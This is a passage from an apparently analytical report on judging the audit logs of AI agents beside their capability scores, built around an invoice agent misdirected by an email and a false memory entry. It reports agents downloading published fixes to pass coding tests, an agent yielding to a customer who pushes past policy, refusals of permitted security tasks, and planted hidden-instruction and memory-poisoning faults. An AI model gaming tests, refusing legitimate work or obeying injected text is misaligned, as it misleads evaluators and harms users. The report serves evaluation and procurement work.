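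Keeping some details for less time than others reduces the amount of stored data further. Suppose the vendor keeps full prompts for 30 days, but keeps tool arguments, approvals and links between entries for 180 days. The supplier complains 50 days after the payment, when the log of the memory edit is 92 days old. The investigator can still follow the links from the payment through the supplier record to the email's identifier, which is enough to show that the harness let an email overwrite the bank details. But the prompts have been deleted, so the investigator can't rerun the model or look for signs that it overlooked a warning in the email.

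Controlled access leaves the log intact but limits who can read it, for example by requiring two people to approve each request and recording every search. This deters people from reading logs out of curiosity, but it also slows the investigator down. It protects less against a thief who copies the storage, and it can't prevent a court order or a sale.

Encryption with a key that only the customer holds protects against some of those risks. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was developing this option for prompts and responses on its servers. Automated checks would report the type and severity of a problem, but OpenAI's staff could not read the text or help to interpret it unless the customer chose to share it. A customer that lost its only key would lose access to the evidence.

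Companies can also suspend deletion when they suspect an incident. This adds little privacy risk because it affects only the runs under investigation. However, it preserves only the records that still exist at that point, so it can't make up for a normal retention period that is too short.

### Scoring retention without a single total

Because of these tradeoffs, a buyer should record five properties separately: period, detail, holder, export format and access time. Here are invented results for two vendors of the invoice agent:

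| Property | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 365 days | 90 days |
| Detail | Tool names and times | Inputs, results, approvals and links to sources |
| Holder | Vendor only | Vendor, with a nightly copy to the customer |
| Export format | PDF | One structured file per run, with identifiers and hashes |
| Access time | 14 days | One hour |

Vendor A keeps its records longer, and its log of the memory edit would still be available for 99 percent of failures after the 14-day wait. But the log contains only tool names and times, so it could not show where the wrong account number came from. Vendor B's own copy could show this, but it would be available for only 55 percent of failures. The customer could raise that to 90 percent by keeping the nightly copies for 180 days.

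The buyer can set a retention target, such as a 90 percent chance that the log of a memory edit still exists when someone needs it. Products pass or fail, with no credit for keeping logs longer than the target requires. The buyer should also limit how long personal data is kept and check that deletion works. A vendor that keeps full prompts for ten years with no way to shorten the period would meet the target but exceed the limit. If a vendor keeps some details longer than others, each kind of detail needs its own row.

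A buyer can't practically wait five years to test a five-year retention claim, but many products let the customer choose the retention period. The buyer can set it to seven days in a trial account, export one run on the first day and again on the sixth, and compare the two files. On the eighth day, the vendor should be unable to produce the run, except from backups whose deletion date it has disclosed. The buyer should time each request, make at least one through the ordinary support channel, and check that the hash verifier still works on the exported file.

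If every log reaches the customer promptly and in full, the vendor's own retention period hardly matters. The customer should then test whether the nightly copy ever misses a run, since a gap may go unnoticed until the vendor's copy has expired. Comparing the number of runs in the two copies every morning would catch most missing logs while the vendor still has the originals.

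## Reporting the scores beside capability

A buyer who has tested a product's log still has to consider the results alongside the product's capability score. That score can be wrong in ways that only a log reveals, so a buyer with poor records has less reason to trust either the score or the log results.

### Checking a capability score against the log

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They used results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all in the same simple harness. The score was pass^5, an estimate of how often an agent would complete a task five times out of five. If an agent succeeds in $c_i$ of $n_i$ attempts at task $i$, the score over $T$ tasks is

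$$\mathrm{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \binom{c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k}, \qquad k = 5$$

With exactly five attempts per task, an agent that succeeds four times gets no credit for that task.

The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then gave two language models the full log and the expected answer, but not the grade, and asked whether the run should have passed. Finally, they checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading, such as a flight date that differed between a reservation and the database.

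Without the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. The two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6 percent on the removed tasks, so most of the increase came from halving the number of tasks while removing almost no successes. The score would have risen just as much if those 25 tasks had been fair but very hard. The correction therefore depends on the manual check, and careful checkers do not always agree. A team at Amazon examined the same tasks separately and reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50. The two language models found 23 and 24 of the 25 faulty tasks, but they also flagged 12 and 9 sound ones. A buyer could use a model to draw up a shortlist of suspect tasks, but a person should make the final decision.

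In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same score, but the logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

Scores can also be too high. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested coding agents on real software bugs whose fixes are already public. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71 percent of their trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access. A grader that only ran the software's tests would have counted the downloaded fixes as successful repairs.

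A failed task doesn't always show a lack of ability either, though a pass rate counts all failures the same way. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a study in which agents based on nine models made 6,390 attempts at 71 cybersecurity challenges. One agent refused the task in 10 percent of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30 percent. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, and two called a tool on fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a call on every turn.

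Refusals are hard to count without reading the logs. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) investigated unexpectedly low scores on a similar test and found agents declining steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" caught only some of the refusals because models phrased them differently.

A buyer can't make any of these checks when trying out a product with a poor log, so its capability score deserves less trust than an equal score from a product with a good log.

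### The model and its harness

The buyer also has to decide whether the capability score belongs to the model alone or to the model and its harness together. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). That run used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard harness, the same model scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

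*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives a fuller comparison for the previous version. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's features, also keeps the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
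| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

A results table that leaves out the harness can badly mislead. The Decoder reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent on the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher on that harness and 99.9 percent on a different one. If a table lists only the 7.8 and 99.9 percent scores, without the harnesses, the whole 92-point difference looks like the result of a better model.

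OpenAI objects to the standard harness because a benchmark always measures the setup along with the model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) shows the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol of retaining its reasoning and turning on compaction. ARC Prize replies that a shared harness keeps comparisons between models fair. Both are right, but they answer different questions. Someone who buys a finished product gets its harness too, so the relevant score for them is that of the model and harness together.

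Researchers disagree about how much the harness usually matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice between leading models. On one coding benchmark, six leading models in the same harness scored within 4.9 points of each other, while Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45.9 to 55.4 percent when its harness was changed to Claude Code.

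Liu and Han point out that most such comparisons use a single run, and that scores vary between runs even when nothing else changes. They ran seven models in three production harnesses and repeated the runs. Changing the harness reversed the result on a median of 13 percent of the hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. But a few pairings differed by much more. OpenCode scored eight to nine points lower than the other two harnesses with one Qwen model, apparently because it doesn't continue responses that reach the length limit. It scored 14 points higher than one of them with a DeepSeek model.

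Two larger comparisons also found that the model matters more than the harness on average. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), average harness effects were below one point, while model averages spanned 27.2 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) put the range between models at 5.2 times the range between harnesses. These results don't fully contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose claim covers only models of similar ability. Including weak models will make the choice of model look more important.

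Averages can also hide what matters most to a buyer, which is how well a particular model works in a particular harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) separates this interaction from the other sources of variation:

$$SS_{\text{total}} = SS_{\text{model}} + SS_{\text{harness}} + SS_{\text{interaction}} + SS_{\text{reruns}}$$

Each $SS$ is a sum of squared differences from an average. In an invented example with one score per pair, model X scores 70 in the first harness and 80 in the second, while model Y scores 78 and 72. Both models average 75, so the model term is 0. The harnesses average 74 and 76, so the harness term is 4. The interaction term is the remaining 64 of the total 68. No model or harness is best in every pairing, so there is only a best pair. Without reruns, however, the buyer can't tell a real interaction from chance.

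*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found, in a test of banking rules, that a model's compliance rank may depend on its harness. One Qwen model was the most compliant of four (93.6 percent) in a harness with a reviewer but the least compliant (82.1 percent) when it had to search for the rules. The evidence that harness effects generally differ between models was only suggestive, and the paper treats the changes in rank as a warning against testing in only one harness.

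All of these figures understate how much the harness matters for traceability, because the harness writes the log. The capability score therefore has to come from the same harness and settings as the log the buyer tested. Otherwise a vendor could quote the capability of a specially tuned version alongside the log of its ordinary product. The harness's name isn't enough to identify it, because popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, according to research cited by Liu and Han.

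### Four ways to combine two scores

In an invented example, three products each attempted 100 tasks, and an investigator tried to trace 100 planted faults from each product's log. The 95 percent Wilson intervals are in brackets.

| Product | Capability | Traceability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 (73–88) | 35 (26–45) |
| B | 74 (65–82) | 80 (71–87) |
| C | 68 (58–76) | 92 (85–96) |

The simplest way to report the scores is in this table. Separate columns keep all the information and leave the reader to weigh the scores, which is a weakness if the reader looks only at the first column.

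A weighted total makes the decision but depends heavily on the weights:

| Capability : traceability | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 58.5 | 77.0 | 80.0 | C |
| 80 : 20 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 72.8 | B |
| 90 : 10 | 77.3 | 74.6 | 70.4 | A |

C wins if capability has less than 67 percent of the weight, B wins between 67 and 85 percent, and A wins above 85 percent. A vendor could defend a weight that makes any of the three win. If capability has 80 percent of the weight and traceability has 20 percent, one extra point of capability makes up for four lost points of traceability, but few buyers could say whether that is a fair exchange.

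The total also depends on how hard the test is. If the buyer had planted harder faults and every traceability score had halved, A rather than B would have won at 80 to 20, even though the products were the same.

With a minimum, the buyer rules out products below a certain traceability score and chooses the most capable of the rest. A minimum of 60 rules out A, and B then wins on capability. The result depends much less on the exact number chosen than it does with a weighted total, because any minimum from 36 to 80 gives the same winner. A minimum also prevents high capability from making up for an unusable log. But a product scoring 59 would fail while one scoring 61 would pass, and harder faults could put every product below the minimum. The buyer should set the minimum before seeing the results, based on how many failures the company can leave unexplained, and test more faults if a product's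 interval includes it.

B's six-point lead over C could also easily be due to chance, since the test has only 100 tasks. Liu and Han estimate that a test with 445 tasks detects a difference of about five points 80% of the time, while one with 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. A buyer might reasonably treat B and C as equally capable and choose C for its log or B for its price.

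The remaining option is a chart with capability on one axis and traceability on the other. It highlights the products that no rival matches or beats on both scores. A, B and C all qualify. A fourth product with scores of 70 and 75 would not, because B is better on both. The chart can help narrow a field of 20 products to five, but it doesn't show which of the five is best, and it may exclude a product whose scores are lower only by chance.

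Separate columns and a minimum score seem best for most purchases. The columns show what the buyer is giving up, and the minimum lets the buyer choose without deciding how many successes an explanation is worth.

### What existing scoreboards leave out

The closest precedent is Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which reports 12 measures of reliability beside accuracy for 15 agents on two benchmarks. The measures fall into four groups: consistency between runs, predictability of failure, robustness to changes in wording or conditions, and safety. The agent with the highest accuracy, 80.0 percent, ranks third on overall reliability.

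The overall figure is the average of the first three groups, so the top agent's 0.82, 0.84 and 0.94 give 0.87. The software company causaLens explains in *What makes AI Agents Reliable?* that safety has its own column because it is different in kind. The same reasoning applies to traceability, since an agent shouldn't be able to offset a missing approval record by giving the same answer every time.

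One of the measures shows why such scores need capability beside them. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

An agent that always succeeds scores 1 on outcome consistency, and so does one that always fails. The least accurate agent in the tracker, at 16.7 percent, scores 0.80, while one with an accuracy of 71.1 percent scores 0.71. Traceability can also be high when capability is low, since an agent that fails every task can leave a perfect log.

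Princeton corrected this formula after outside readers found a mistake. The original gave 0 to any task with mixed results, so four successes in five attempts scored 0 instead of 0.36. Princeton also blocked three ways agents could reach the answers to one benchmark. Readers could find the formula error because Princeton had published its method, which is a good reason to publish the method behind a traceability score too.

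None of the 12 measures covers the log itself. Some compare the steps an agent took in different runs, but Princeton's harness recorded those steps. If a vendor sold the same model in a product that stores nothing, readers could not tell from the tracker's scores.

Other scoreboards have similar gaps:

| Scoreboard | What it shows beside the capability score | What a buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
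| Princeton's tracker | Reliability and safety | Whether a product's own log is good enough to explain a failure |
| ARC Prize's leaderboard | Cost per task and the harness | Whether an investigator could get the reasoning that the Provider Adapter keeps |
| SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench | Logs of the test runs | What the product records in ordinary use |

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* is a useful model for presenting the scores because it plots score against cost instead of merging them. The logs published with coding benchmarks let outsiders check the capability scores, as Kirgis and colleagues recommend, but the benchmarks don't grade the logs. The Auditability Card describes the log but gives no capability score.

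### The case against scoring traceability

Preventing a failure is better than explaining it. The company in the invoice case would rather have kept its money than know where the wrong account number came from, and a rule that someone must phone the supplier before changing bank details would probably have prevented the loss. On this view, a buyer should spend its limited testing time on reliability.

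This is right for known risks. A buyer who has to choose between that phone call and a better log should choose the phone call. But preventing a second failure usually depends on explaining the first, because different causes need different fixes. Reliability testing also depends on logs, as the persuasion results on τ-bench show. None of the studies above measures how much a company saves by spending on logs instead of prevention, so dividing a budget between the two remains a matter of judgement.

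A related objection is that better models will fail less, which will make traceability less important. The three products give a way to test this. Multiplying the failure rate by the share of faults that the investigator couldn't trace gives the expected number of unexplained failures per 100 tasks:

| Product | Failures | Share untraced | Unexplained failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 65% | 11.7 |
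| B | 26 | 20% | 5.2 |
| C | 32 | 8% | 2.6 |

Product A fails least often but leaves the most failures unexplained. To match product B on unexplained failures without improving its log, A would have to complete 92 percent of tasks. That is possible, since Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93 to 95 percent of the tasks in Liu and Han's larger set. The calculation assumes that real failures are as easy to trace as planted ones, so it probably overstates how many failures can be traced for all three products.

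So the objection is partly correct. A much better model can make up for a poor log if the company gives it the same amount of work, but a company that trusts its agent more will probably give it more. If the failure rate halves and the number of payments triples, there are more failures than before. Rare failures are also harder to reproduce. An investigator would need about 3,000 reruns for a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand failure, so the original log may be the only evidence. A Princeton study found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months, but the newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest.

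Any published score also gives vendors a target. A vendor could add log fields that nobody needs or learn which faults the testers plant. Capability scores already have this problem, as the downloaded bug fixes show. Testers can limit it by publishing the method but keeping the faults secret and replacing them after each round. They should also score what an investigator finds rather than how many fields the log has. The main way to raise a score is then to make failures easier to trace. These measures work less well against a vendor that improves its logging only for trial accounts, but the buyer can detect that by repeating a few tests after the purchase.

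The objection with the most practical force is that one number hides which failures are untraceable. Suppose the 100 planted faults were of four types, with 25 of each:

| Type of fault | B traced | C traced |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reply from a tool | 25 | 24 |
| Hidden instructions in a document | 25 | 23 |
| Rule lost in a summary | 25 | 23 |
| False entry in memory | 5 | 22 |
| Total | 80 | 92 |

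B passes the overall minimum of 60 percent, but the buyer probably couldn't use its log to explain the misdirected payment, which began with a false entry in memory. If the buyer applies the minimum to each type of failure, B fails and C wins. This objection is correct, so scores should be published with a breakdown by type of failure. The buyer should apply the minimum to every type that it must be able to explain.

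### Whether better records reduce capability

If thorough logging made agents slower or less capable, buyers would face a tradeoff. Recording tools add only microseconds to milliseconds per step, but their effect on capability is less certain. There seems to be no published experiment comparing an agent's scores on the same tasks with full and minimal logging.

In principle, logging should have close to zero effect on an agent's performance. A harness can copy each prompt and result without changing what the model sees. In Hagar's auditing tool, for example, a separate extension writes the log, which the agent can't access. A delay from logging could still matter in a test with a strict time limit. Kirgis and colleagues note that small differences in efficiency can have large effects when runs end in timeouts. Some measures that improve records also change the task. An agent that has to give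 a source for every claim or wait for an approval receives different instructions, and it may do better or worse as a result.

In the ARC Prize results, GPT-6 Astra did far better in the harness that keeps its earlier reasoning, which evaluators can't see. Its runs there were also about 3.66 times faster in total, and it used 49 percent fewer tokens on the games it solved in both harnesses. The model benefited from having its earlier reasoning available, but nothing suggests that hiding the reasoning from evaluators helped. The score would presumably stay the same if OpenAI gave investigators a copy, so the results don't establish a tradeoff between capability and auditability. They do show that the most capable setup on the market may also have incomplete records, because of the provider's choices rather than a technical limit.

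A buyer can run the missing experiment by giving the agent the same tasks with full logging on and off, and repeating each run. This would reveal only a large loss, because small differences take many tasks to detect. Liu and Han estimate that detecting a five-point difference takes about 445 tasks. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a two-point difference would take about 2,800.

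### A model results row

A published result should let someone else repeat the test and judge how far to trust it. Here is the row for product B, turned on its side:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and harness | Product B, harness version 4.2.1, default settings with full logging on |
| Model | Exact version requested, and the version the provider returned |
| Capability | 74 of 100 tasks (65–82%); reruns gave 72 and 75 |
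| Faults traced | 80 of 100 (71–87%) |
| Weakest type of fault | False entries in memory, 5 of 25 (9–39%) |
| Other log results | Recorded rerun works; hash chain with outside checkpoint; kept for 180 days |
| Test materials | Invoice tasks and planted faults, third set; two investigators who had not seen the faults |
| Test dates | 23–27 November 2026 |

The reruns are needed because the interval accounts only for the choice of tasks, and an agent's score can also change between runs on the same tasks. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of an unchanged setup differed by up to six points. Replay, integrity and retention are reported in words because converting a value like "180 days" into points would bring back the problem of how to weight them.

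The harness version and the dates also limit how long the row is valid. A buyer can't repeat 100 investigations after every release, but it can replant a few faults of each type after a major update, starting with the weakest types. If the investigator can't trace faults that were traceable in November, the vendor has probably changed what the harness records, and the buyer should withdraw the old score until someone has repeated the full test.

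## Writing the scores into a purchase

Test results are most useful before the buyer signs, while the vendor still wants the sale. In the invoice case, the company would grade the agent's work by the harm a failure could cause and set minimum scores to match. It would then ask each vendor for documents, run an acceptance test, agree on terms, and retest the agent after updates.

### From harm to a minimum score

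The Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), recommends release criteria that reflect an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its work and the range of things it can do. It leaves the criteria themselves to whoever deploys the agent. The company might use three grades:

| Worst result of a failure | Example | Minimum for the log |
|---|---|---|
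| Someone catches it before it has any effect | The agent drafts emails that a clerk sends | A person can step through each run |
| The company can undo it cheaply | The agent files an invoice under the wrong department | Complete entries for every file change |
| Someone loses money or rights | The agent pays suppliers | Complete entries for payments, approvals and memory edits; 80 percent of planted faults traced; a checkpoint held outside the vendor |

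The grade should depend on the worst action the agent's permissions allow. An agent that mostly sorts mail but can also make payments belongs in the last row. The company can lower the grade by removing the payment permission and having a clerk send each payment.

The 80 percent figure comes from the number of unexplained failures the company can accept. If the agent makes $N$ payments a year, a share $f$ of them go wrong, and the company can accept $u$ unexplained failures, the minimum share of traceable failures is

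$$t_{\min} = 1 - \frac{u}{Nf}$$

If an agent makes 10,000 payments a year and one in 1,000 goes wrong, a buyer who accepts two unexplained failures a year needs a minimum of 1 − 2/10, or 80 percent. But nobody knows the failure rate, $f$, before the agent starts work. If three payments in 1,000 go wrong, a log that explains 80 percent of failures will leave six a year unexplained. Planted faults are also probably easier to trace than real ones, so a cautious buyer would set the minimum higher.

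### Documents to request

The Auditability Card covers most of what the company needs to ask about the log. The company should also request a sample log from an ordinary run, the harness version and settings the vendor is offering, and a list of who holds each part of the trace.

The remaining document gives the retirement date of the underlying model. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) gives a current example. On 30 September, Anthropic told developers that one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. OpenAI planned to shut down its Evals dashboard, a testing tool, on the same day. A buyer who relied on both would have had to replace the model and the tool for testing its successor at the same time.

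### What public buyers ask for

Private buyers can borrow wording from public purchasing rules. One of the most detailed rules on agents' records is the AI clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for US federal agencies. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, it covers agentic systems in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data.

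The paragraph on traces, as Zava describes it, requires the contractor to provide a summary of the agent's recorded intermediate actions, its choices between models, the sources it retrieved and the access that human reviewers had. The summary must be available through a documented API, with an audit trail for administrators. The clause includes a warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

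However, the duty covers these functions only to the extent that the system performs and records them. If a harness never logs blocked payments, a summary that omits them may still comply. If a required capability is missing when the government awards the contract, the contractor can offer an interim method and make its best effort to develop the capability.

The first draft was stricter. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required agents to summarise the steps from input to output, including decision points, reasons for model choices, and links to sources with relevant excerpts. A later draft still asked for intermediate steps, and sellers objected. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that companies that build on other firms' models cannot compel those firms to disclose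 these steps. The objection is reasonable for steps inside the model provider's systems, but it doesn't excuse a vendor from logging its own harness.

The clause binds a contractor once it is in the contract. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that it is a "class deviation" from GSA's regulations, which remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. Zava and Will describe several other terms that affect traceability:

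| Subject | What the clause provides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The government may run its own automated benchmarks on the system its users have | The contractor owes only best efforts to provide the tools |
| New models | Access to the successor alongside the old model, for 30 days for a major version or 15 for a minor one | The contractor owes only reasonable efforts |
| Harmful changes | Notice within seven days of identifying a change that degrades performance, truthfulness or guardrails | Removing a field from the log might not count |
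| End of contract | Deletion of government data, with written proof | Deletion can destroy evidence of failures nobody has found, unless the government orders otherwise in writing |
| Suspension | The government may stop using the model at any time | Stopping does not recover the missing evidence |

The final clause also makes it less clear who owns the logs. GSA's first draft counted them as government data, so the government owned them and could export them. According to Wiley's alert, the final definition of data outputs excludes "technical system-level generated information", which a contractor might read as covering parts of a trace. A private contract should state that the whole trace is the customer's data.

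Other public documents require less or don't bind vendors. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes December 2025 guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. The guidance directed agencies to revise their purchasing policies and imposed documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors, but it was about ideological bias in models.

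Singapore's framework for agentic AI, as Bengio and colleagues quote it, calls for identity management to "track individual agent behaviour and establish who holds accountability for each agent". The framework is guidance for organisations, not a condition of sale. In the United States, NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026. In a separate project on evaluation probes, NIST is still asking engineers and compliance officers which measurement problems matter most, and it presents the probes as a method that organisations can test and adapt. The EU AI Act's logging duties will become binding in December 2027 at the earliest, and they probably won't cover an agent that pays invoices.

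### Dividing the logging duties

Bengio and colleagues divide responsibility for the audit trail among three parties. The orchestration layer in the last row is the software that passes work between agents.

| Party | Duty in the companion report | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, and let users inspect it | The vendor |
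| Deployer | Adapt the logging to the use, protect the logs, make tampering evident and set up alerts | The company |
| Operator of the orchestration layer | Keep the trail coherent across agents and organisations | The vendor, for its own agents |

Two of these duties are hard to carry out as written. The developer's reasoning traces are supposed to include how retrieved information influenced decisions, which a harness can't record directly. The deployer is responsible for protecting the logs, but in the invoice case they are stored on the vendor's servers, so the company can meet this duty only if the contract gives it a copy or a checkpoint.

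The division also assumes that somebody operates a common orchestration layer. Suppose the supplier's agent sends the invoices and the bank uses another agent to screen payments. Three organisations each hold part of the trace, and none controls the software that connects them. The companion report's guidance on auditability includes no fallback for this case. An investigator would have to ask all three for their logs and match the entries by time and amount, but this matching fails if two similar payments went out in the same minute.

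The company can reduce this problem by naming one party, probably the vendor, to assemble the trace from every source it can reach. The agent can also put its run's identifier in the payment reference, so that the same identifier appears in the bank's record and the agent's log. If a party refuses to share its log, the investigator should mark that part of the trace as unknown and not assume the fault lay there.

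### An acceptance test for the invoice agent

The test should use the version and settings that the company will receive, connected to a dummy bank, mail server and purchasing system. The following specification would suit an agent that makes payments:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Planted faults | 40 that each caused a failure, ten of each type: wrong tool replies, hidden instructions, rules lost in summaries and false memory entries |
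| Clean runs | 20, mixed in at random |
| Investigators | Two people who did not plant the faults and do not work for the vendor |
| Time limit | 60 minutes per log |
| Correct answer | Both the step and the input that caused the failure |
| Pass mark | At least 32 of 40 faults traced, at least seven of each type, and no more than two clean runs blamed |
| Log contents | All eight actions for a payment above the spending limit, with complete entries for payments, approvals and memory edits |

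Each investigator would examine 30 logs, which takes up to 30 hours. They should first spend half a day learning the vendor's tools on practice runs, so that the vendor can't later blame a poor result on their inexperience. Planting the faults adds more time, because it will take about 80 attempts if the agent resists half of them.

Before the first run, the company should send the vendor a hash of the answer key so that neither side can change the answers unnoticed. It should keep the key, the exported logs, the investigators' written answers and times, the versions and settings, and a list of the faults the agent resisted. If the product fails, the company can show the vendor the missed cases and use new ones in the next test.

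The chance of passing depends on the share of faults that the investigators could trace in the long run. If that share is the same for all four types and the faults are independent, the marks for traced faults give these results:

| Traceable in the long run | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 94% |
| 80% | 49% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 60% | Under 1% |

The test therefore separates good logs from poor ones, but a product exactly at the company's minimum passes only about half the time. A stricter pass mark of 36 out of 40 would reject more than a third of products whose true rate is 90 percent. To pass 95 percent of products at 80 percent and fail 95 percent of those at 70 percent, the company would need about 200 faults. With only 40, it also shouldn't rank two passing products on a difference of a few points.

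The minimum for each type also matters. Suppose investigators can trace every fault except false memory entries, of which they can trace only 20 percent. They would still trace at least 32 of the 40 faults about 62 percent of the time, but they would trace at least seven of the ten memory faults less than one time in a thousand.

### Terms in plain words

If the product passes, the company needs a contract that keeps the tested log available. A lawyer would have to adapt the following draft to local law, and the periods are examples:

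1. The customer owns the full trace of every run. The vendor sends a copy each night in an open format, with the identifiers that link each entry to its sources.
2. The vendor gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model, the harness or the contents of the log, and lets the customer test the new version beside the old one. If a supplier gives the vendor less notice, the vendor forwards it within two working days.
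3. The vendor keeps the logs for 180 days after the contract ends, then deletes them and confirms this in writing. The customer may shorten this period, or extend it for runs under investigation.
4. When the customer reports a suspected failure, the vendor stops deleting the relevant logs within one day. It provides an engineer within two working days, requests any records its suppliers hold and reruns the task on dummy systems at the customer's request.
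5. If a full retest falls below a minimum score, the vendor has 30 days to correct it. Until then, the customer may stop the agent from making payments and pay half the fee. If the next test also fails, the customer may leave without a penalty.
6. If the vendor cannot produce a record it agreed to keep, it bears the loss unless it can show that something outside its control caused the failure.

The export term can borrow wording from GSA's first draft, which required an export good enough for "reconstruction of the data and relationships within a separate system". A PDF of the invoice run would not meet that standard, because nobody could use it to rebuild the links from the payment to the memory edit.

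The notice period has to allow for suppliers that the vendor doesn't control. Zava explains that when a third party retires a model, GSA's clause gives the contractor five business days to forward the notice. In the Claude Sonnet example, the customer would have had 54 days left, enough to run a full acceptance test if the successor model was already available.

The last term matters most when the log is missing, because without the term a vendor might be better off losing a log than producing one that shows its harness was at fault. Vendors will resist the term, and a buyer may have to accept a cap on the amount. GSA made a similar compromise on the cost of decommissioning a system. Will reports that a contractor terminated for cause owes no more than 25 percent of the order's value towards that cost.

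### Retesting after an update

After most updates, the company can plant three faults of each type and run the full test only if investigators miss two or more of any type. If an update removes the link between memory entries and their sources, investigators will probably miss all three memory faults. If they can still trace 90 percent of faults of every type, they will miss enough by chance to trigger the full test about 11 percent of the time.

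The short test of twelve faults will not reliably reveal a gradual decline. If the rate for one type falls from 90 to 50 percent, the test will show a problem with that type only half the time. The company should therefore repeat the full test once a year and whenever the vendor replaces the model. It should run the short test even when the vendor reports no changes, because a vendor may not realise that an update has altered the log.

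### How scoring can fail in a purchase

Vendors can meet a written requirement without making failures easier to trace. A vendor could provide a documented API and an audit trail that both return only tool names and times, and a purchasing officer with a checklist would mark the requirement as met. Zava recommends retrieving a summary during the pilot and looking for what is missing, which would expose the problem within minutes. The contract should therefore base its pass mark on the causes investigators find, not the features the vendor supplies.

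A vendor may also turn on full logging for the trial but leave it off in the standard package. GSA's right to test the system as deployed guards against this. A private buyer can run a similar check after delivery by repeating a few faults from an ordinary user's account, without telling the vendor when.

Small buyers have less power to insist on any of this. According to Wiley's alert, GSA's clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept with a click, but a company with 20 employees usually has to accept the vendor's terms. It can still choose between vendors on their standard export and retention terms, keep its own record of approvals and bank payments, and avoid long contracts. It can also let the agent prepare payments but not send them, which reduces the harm from a poor log that the company can't improve.

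Testing costs can favour large vendors. A new log field costs roughly the same to build for five customers as for 5,000, and a start-up may have nobody free to support an acceptance test. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked GSA to phase in its clause and reduce the compliance burden. GSA narrowed the duties it passes down the supply chain, which Will reports now apply only to subcontractors that handle government data. A private buyer can limit the cost by reserving the full test for agents that could cause serious harm.

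Buyers could also share results, but they would need a tester they all trust. Bengio and colleagues give third-party evaluators the job of checking agents independently in realistic environments, but no established organisation seems to do this for the logs of commercial agents. If vendors pay the tester, it has a reason to be lenient, and if each buyer pays, buyers again bear the cost that sharing was meant to avoid. A shared result would also apply only to buyers who use the same harness version and settings.

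### Voluntary or mandatory scores

The case for voluntary scores is that the measures are too new to put into law. Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a complete log, and the result of a tracing test depends on who investigates and which faults are planted. If a law required a score of 80 percent, vendors could look for testers who plant easy faults. A company buying an agent to draft emails would also have to pay for tests it doesn't need. Under a voluntary system, buyers can try different methods and drop those that don't help.

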